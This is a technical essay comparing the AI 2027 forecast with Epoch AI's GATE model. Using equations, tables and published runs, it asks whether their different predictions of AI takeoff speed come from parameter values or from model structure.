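AI 2027 and GATE differ partly in their equations and partly in their parameter values. If the gap in predicted AI progress came mostly from the parameter values, better measurements could close it. They might not if it came from the equations, because the two models could still predict different takeoffs with the same values.

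A difference between the models is one of parameters if some permitted setting of one model reproduces the other's result. Otherwise, it is structural. GATE's permitted settings are those within the parameter ranges given in the paper. For AI 2027, the closest equivalents are the 80% intervals that Kokotajlo and Lifland put around their human-only times.

Changing parameters within AI 2027's own intervals is enough to make its takeoff as slow as GATE's, though not to reproduce GATE's growth in output. At the upper end of its range, people would need 380 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, and that step alone would take nearly six calendar years at the median multipliers. It is much harder to tell whether GATE can reproduce AI 2027's fast takeoff.

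Running GATE at the edges of its ranges is a poor way to separate the effects of structure from those of parameters. *GATE* warns that the solver may fail at extreme values and asks users to be especially careful with the substitution parameter, risk aversion and the FLOP gap. An earlier version of Epoch AI's documentation advises anyone who gets an odd result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result jumps. A solver failure reveals a problem with the software, not the equations, so most of the tests below use GATE's equations directly.

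### Sorting the differences

| Difference | AI 2027's takeoff forecast | GATE's default and permitted range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research input | Researchers, human and AI | Dollars, with no alternative | Structure |
| Research exponent | About 0.32 for extra workers | 0.14 (0.0625 to 1) | Parameter, but fixed for the whole run |
| Fishing-out exponent | None; human-only times get longer | 0.32 (0.1 to 1) | Parameter |
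| Ceiling on software efficiency | None | 10,000 (50 to 100 million) | Parameter |
| Adjustment costs | None; training compute is fixed | Exponent of 4 (3 to 5), timescale of two years (1 to 4) | Parameter for how fast compute grows; structure for holding it fixed |
| Full-automation requirement | None; milestones compare AI with people | 10^36.5 (10³³ to 10⁴¹) | Parameter |
| Top of the capability scale | Superintelligence | Every task that people do | Structure |
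| Time step | None stated | One year | Structure by the letter of the test, though a programmer could change it |
| Who invests | Nobody; the company's chips are given | A planner for the whole world | Structure |

AI 2027 holds training compute fixed, and GATE has no setting that does the same. *GATE* suggests that one could cap large training runs to imitate regulation, but its list of parameters contains no such cap. The closest option is to set adjustment costs at their steepest, with an exponent of 5 and a timescale of four years. Spending $25 trillion on chips then still multiplies the starting stock of compute by 2.6 in a year, compared with 6 at the defaults and 19 at the loosest settings. Growing compute makes GATE's AI progress faster than it would be with fixed compute, so this difference can't explain why AI 2027's progress is faster still.

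The full-automation requirement has a large effect on dates. If it is 10³³ operations, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the largest training run has to reach about 3 × 10³⁰ effective operations, given as much running compute as GATE allows. A planner that spent $25 trillion a year on chips at the default adjustment costs and used all its compute for training could reach that by the end of 2028, even if chips got no better and the software research budget never grew. Using half the compute for training would delay this to the spring of 2029.

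A permitted setting of GATE's parameters can bring full automation to within a year of April 2028, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence. But the causes of progress in the two models are very different. By 2028, the planner in this GATE example has 70 times as much raw compute as at the start of 2025, while its software is only about four times as efficient. In AI 2027's takeoff, training compute stays constant and all the progress comes from software.

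Users can also adjust part of how GATE treats investment. Its add-ons for research benefits and uncertainty reduce the planner's spending, but they don't replace the planner with a company that could outbid its rivals for chips.

### Putting AI 2027's research speed into GATE

GATE's software progress may be slower because its equation makes research get harder too quickly. If so, progress should stay slow even with AI 2027's faster research. A hundredfold rise in software efficiency is a convenient benchmark because it is halfway to GATE's default ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

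Leaving out the ceiling, and with research going at a steady speed, GATE's equation gives

years = (100^φ − 1) / (0.7 × φ × m)

Here φ is the fishing-out exponent, 0.7 is the starting growth rate of 70% a year, and m is how many times faster research goes than it does with the 2025 budget. With φ at 0.32 and an unchanged budget, the answer is

(4.37 − 1) / (0.7 × 0.32) ≈ 15 years

A budget 100 times as large raises m to only 1.9 (100^0.14), which shortens the time to 7.9 years. Setting m to 25, AI 2027's multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, shortens it to 0.60 years, or about seven months.

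With the ceiling, the equation has to be solved numerically. The other rows of the table vary how quickly research gets harder:

| How quickly research gets harder | 2025 budget | 100 times the budget, exponent 0.14 | 25 times the research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (φ = 0, no ceiling) | 6.6 years | 3.5 years | 0.26 years |
| φ = 0.112, no ceiling | 8.6 years | 4.5 years | 0.34 years |
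| φ = 0.32, no ceiling | 15.0 years | 7.9 years | 0.60 years |
| φ = 0.32, ceiling of 10,000 | 22.6 years | 11.9 years | 0.90 years |
| φ = 1, no ceiling | 141 years | 74 years | 5.7 years |

These figures treat growth as continuous. If growth were computed in yearly steps, as in GATE, the times in the two rows where φ is 0.32 would be a little over a year longer at the 2025 budget.

Diminishing returns slow software progress in GATE, but they are not the main reason it is slower than in AI 2027. At GATE's defaults, the fishing-out exponent and the ceiling together make a hundredfold gain in software take 3.4 times as long as it would if research never got harder. A multiplier of 25 easily outweighs that. If research went at the speed forecast in AI 2027, software could improve a hundredfold in less than a year, even under GATE's assumptions about how hard research gets.

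Parameters could be the main reason for the disagreement if φ were 1, the top of its permitted range. The hundredfold gain would then take 5.7 years even with the multiplier. But this value fits the evidence poorly. Combined with an exponent of 0.4 for researchers, it implies returns to software research of 0.4, below the range of 0.5 to 3 that Erdil and others estimated.

The two models also describe diminishing returns in much the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies the AI's skill by the same factor. Without the ceiling, GATE's equation implies the same rule for software efficiency, with a factor of about 9 when φ is 0.32.

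The two models also require similar amounts of research. Under GATE's default equation, a hundredfold gain in software efficiency would take 22.6 years at the 2025 budget. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that people would take 23 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. Nobody knows how much software efficiency separates those two milestones, so the match may be a coincidence, but the figures are no reason to think that research gets harder much faster in GATE than in AI 2027.

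GATE's returns to research spending can also be applied to AI 2027, whose median case contains about 118 years of human research. If the company could speed this research up only as much as a hundredfold budget does in GATE, the takeoff would take 62 years. If it spent all of world output on software research every year, the takeoff would still take 29 years. AI 2027's takeoff takes ten months rather than decades because of its multipliers.

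The calculation assumes a multiplier of 25, so it doesn't show that 25 is realistic. If a shortage of experiment compute capped the speed-up at six, as substitution estimates from manufacturing would suggest, the hundredfold gain would take 3.8 years with the ceiling.

GATE's yearly time step is also a problem here. A simple calculation in yearly steps applies the growth rate at the start of each year to the whole year. With a multiplier of 25 and the ceiling, software efficiency is about 18 after one step and 105 after the second, so a gain that should take 0.9 years takes two. *GATE* reports that once the steps are short enough, shortening them further gives similar results. A year is probably short enough for GATE's usual results, but too long for a takeoff that lasts ten months.

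### What happens when money can buy speed

The best argument that the disagreement is about parameters is that GATE can technically reproduce AI 2027's fast software progress. With the research exponent set to 1, the top of GATE's permitted range, a 25-fold speed-up costs $125 billion a year, which GATE's planner can easily afford.

Taken literally, *GATE*'s parameter ranges rule out the setting, because they limit the constant θ to between 0.001 and 1,000. For growth to start at 70% a year with a budget of $5 billion, θ has to fall as the research exponent rises. It drops below 0.001 once the exponent passes about 0.29, and an exponent of 1 needs a θ of about 10⁻¹⁰. But Epoch AI's current documentation describes θ as a constant used to fit the model to observed growth, so its range probably shouldn't count against the setting.

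The more serious problem is that the speed-up can begin before AI can do any research. Suppose the planner spends 1% of world output, or $1.1 trillion, on software research in 2025. With an exponent of 1, research goes 220 times as fast, and even with the ceiling, software efficiency rises a hundredfold in about five weeks. At that point AI can do only 10% of the economy's tasks, and these need not include research. Applying the high exponent to human researchers too assumes that companies could hire any number of them without raising pay or duplicating work.

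In AI 2027, more spending cannot produce this speed until AI can do the research. If automating coding took ten years longer than expected, AI 2027's takeoff would start ten years later. In GATE with an exponent of 1, software would still take off in 2025, provided the planner still chose to fund the research.

Users could hide this difference with GATE's uncertainty add-on by making the planner nearly certain that automation will stop at, say, 15% of tasks. The planner would then have little reason to spend heavily on research until AI passed 15%. At that point it would learn that full automation is possible and raise the research budget, and with an exponent of 1, software progress would jump. The resulting chart could look a lot like AI 2027's takeoff, but the jump would come from the planner's change in beliefs. A planner that had been optimistic about automation from the start would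 have produced the same jump in 2025.

The speed of software progress therefore depends partly on parameters, but the reason it speeds up is structural. *GATE* lists four main directions for future work: markets in place of the planner, limits on data, research outside AI, and further limits on building compute. None would remove this structural difference, because none would make software research depend on what AI can do.

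### Whether GATE models automated AI research

AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, described GATE quite differently in the December 2025 post that introduced its new model. According to the post, GATE and Davidson's takeoff model both split AI research into many tasks, and the research input depends on the share of those tasks that AI can do, as well as on the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers. If this were true of GATE, its research input would depend on AI ability after all, and much more of the disagreement would come down to parameters.

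In *GATE*, the growth rate of software efficiency depends only on how efficient software already is, how close it is to the ceiling, and how many dollars the planner spends on research. The share of tasks that AI can do appears only in the equations for digital workers and output, and experiment compute doesn't appear at all. Epoch AI's current documentation has the same equation for software.

Other parts of the post's description fit GATE, such as how the model sets the full-automation requirement and calculates effective compute. *GATE* defines the FLOP gap as the distance between 20% and 100% automation, as the post says, but those percentages refer to all work in the economy, not to AI research. GATE takes the idea of the gap from Davidson, so the most likely explanation is that the post was written by people who knew his model well and assumed that GATE had kept more of it.

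In GATE, the same budget doesn't produce faster progress once AI can do the research, as it would have to in a model of automated research. So the fact that money can pay for AI researchers as well as human ones is not enough to defend the post.

### Published runs

Nobody appears to have published a run of GATE with AI 2027's multipliers, or of AI 2027 with GATE's research equation. The closest comparison comes from Ryan Greenblatt's pre-release review of GATE, which Epoch AI published. GATE's website offers several sets of preset parameters, including one that uses 95th-percentile values. Greenblatt wrote that the results of this scenario were "much less aggressive than my median takeoff".

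Greenblatt's median was faster than even the preset's result, and if the preset works as *GATE* describes, this is stronger evidence of a structural difference than it may seem. *GATE* describes the presets as sets of percentile values for the individual parameters. Setting many parameters to aggressive values at once is far more extreme than the 95th percentile of the model's results. If only five independent parameters mattered, the chance of all five being at or beyond their 95th percentiles would be about one in three million.

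Greenblatt then changed some settings. He tentatively thought that he disagreed with the modelling choices and couldn't make up for them by adjusting the parameters. He was unsure of this, partly because he had trouble with the website. Simulations ran slowly with no obvious sign that they were running, and one never finished. He also couldn't tell which parameters differed from those in earlier models, and he suggested that Epoch AI add presets closer to the views of people like him.

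His report has other weaknesses as evidence. The review doesn't state his median takeoff or the results he got from the preset, so readers can't check how large the gap was. A short search could have missed a suitable setting, and a preset based on 95th-percentile values may stop well short of a research exponent of 1. His view is credible mainly because the equations support it.

AI Futures Project also reports that, with its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence) in 2034. The post doesn't define AGI here, but GATE's nearest equivalent is full automation. That date would be about six years after Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence. The 2034 forecast doesn't include automated AI research, although the post's description of GATE implies that it does.

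The post also gives results for Davidson's model, which show that changing the parameters alone can move the predicted date of AGI by about a decade. With the settings Davidson chose, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The updated version of Davidson's model, which includes automated AI research, also gives earlier dates than GATE. This is what we would expect if leaving out automated research made GATE's dates later. But the models also use different numbers, and Davidson's are newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that omission.

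AI Futures Project, by contrast, says that when it replaced its AI 2027 timelines model, the changes to the model affected its views more than the new evidence did. But all of these dates are for the arrival of advanced AI, and a model can move the predicted date by years without changing the predicted length of the takeoff that follows.

### Why no percentage follows

The disagreement between the two models can't be divided exactly into a share from structure and a share from parameters, because the effect of changing any one structural assumption or parameter depends on the others.

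The hundredfold gain in software efficiency takes 22.6 years with GATE's ceiling and the 2025 budget, and 0.60 years with no ceiling and a multiplier of 25. The ceiling's share of that 22-year difference has no single correct value, because it depends on the order of the changes and the scale used. Removing the ceiling first saves 7.6 years, or 34% of the difference. Removing it after applying the multiplier saves only 0.3 years, or about 1%. On a logarithmic scale, the ceiling's share is 11% in either order.

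In that example a logarithmic scale at least gives a single answer. It doesn't help when a structural change and a parameter affect each other directly. Suppose that research input, instead of staying constant, grew in proportion to software efficiency, as it might if AI did the research. Without the ceiling, and with φ at 0.32, a hundredfold gain would take:

| Research exponent | Constant research input | Research input grows with software efficiency |
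|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 15.0 years | 10.2 years |
| 0.4 | 15.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 15.0 years | 2.0 years |

Raising the exponent from 0.14 to 1 saves no time unless the research input also changes. Changing the structure saves 4.8 years at an exponent of 0.14, and making both changes saves 13 years. The remaining 8.2 years come from combining the two changes, and there is no principled way to divide them between structure and parameters.

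So agreeing on structure would not settle the size of the effect. If Epoch AI let AI do software research in GATE but kept the exponent at 0.14, software progress would speed up much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. And if both teams agreed on an exponent of 1 but GATE kept measuring research in dollars, they would still disagree about when the acceleration begins.

The full version of GATE has many more such interactions. The planner reallocates output and compute in response to every change, so a higher research exponent changes both the research budget and what it achieves. About a year after releasing GATE, Epoch AI noted that the model has more than forty parameters and that some of the add-ons make its simulations especially unstable. Testing every combination of just two values for each of forty parameters would take about a trillion runs.
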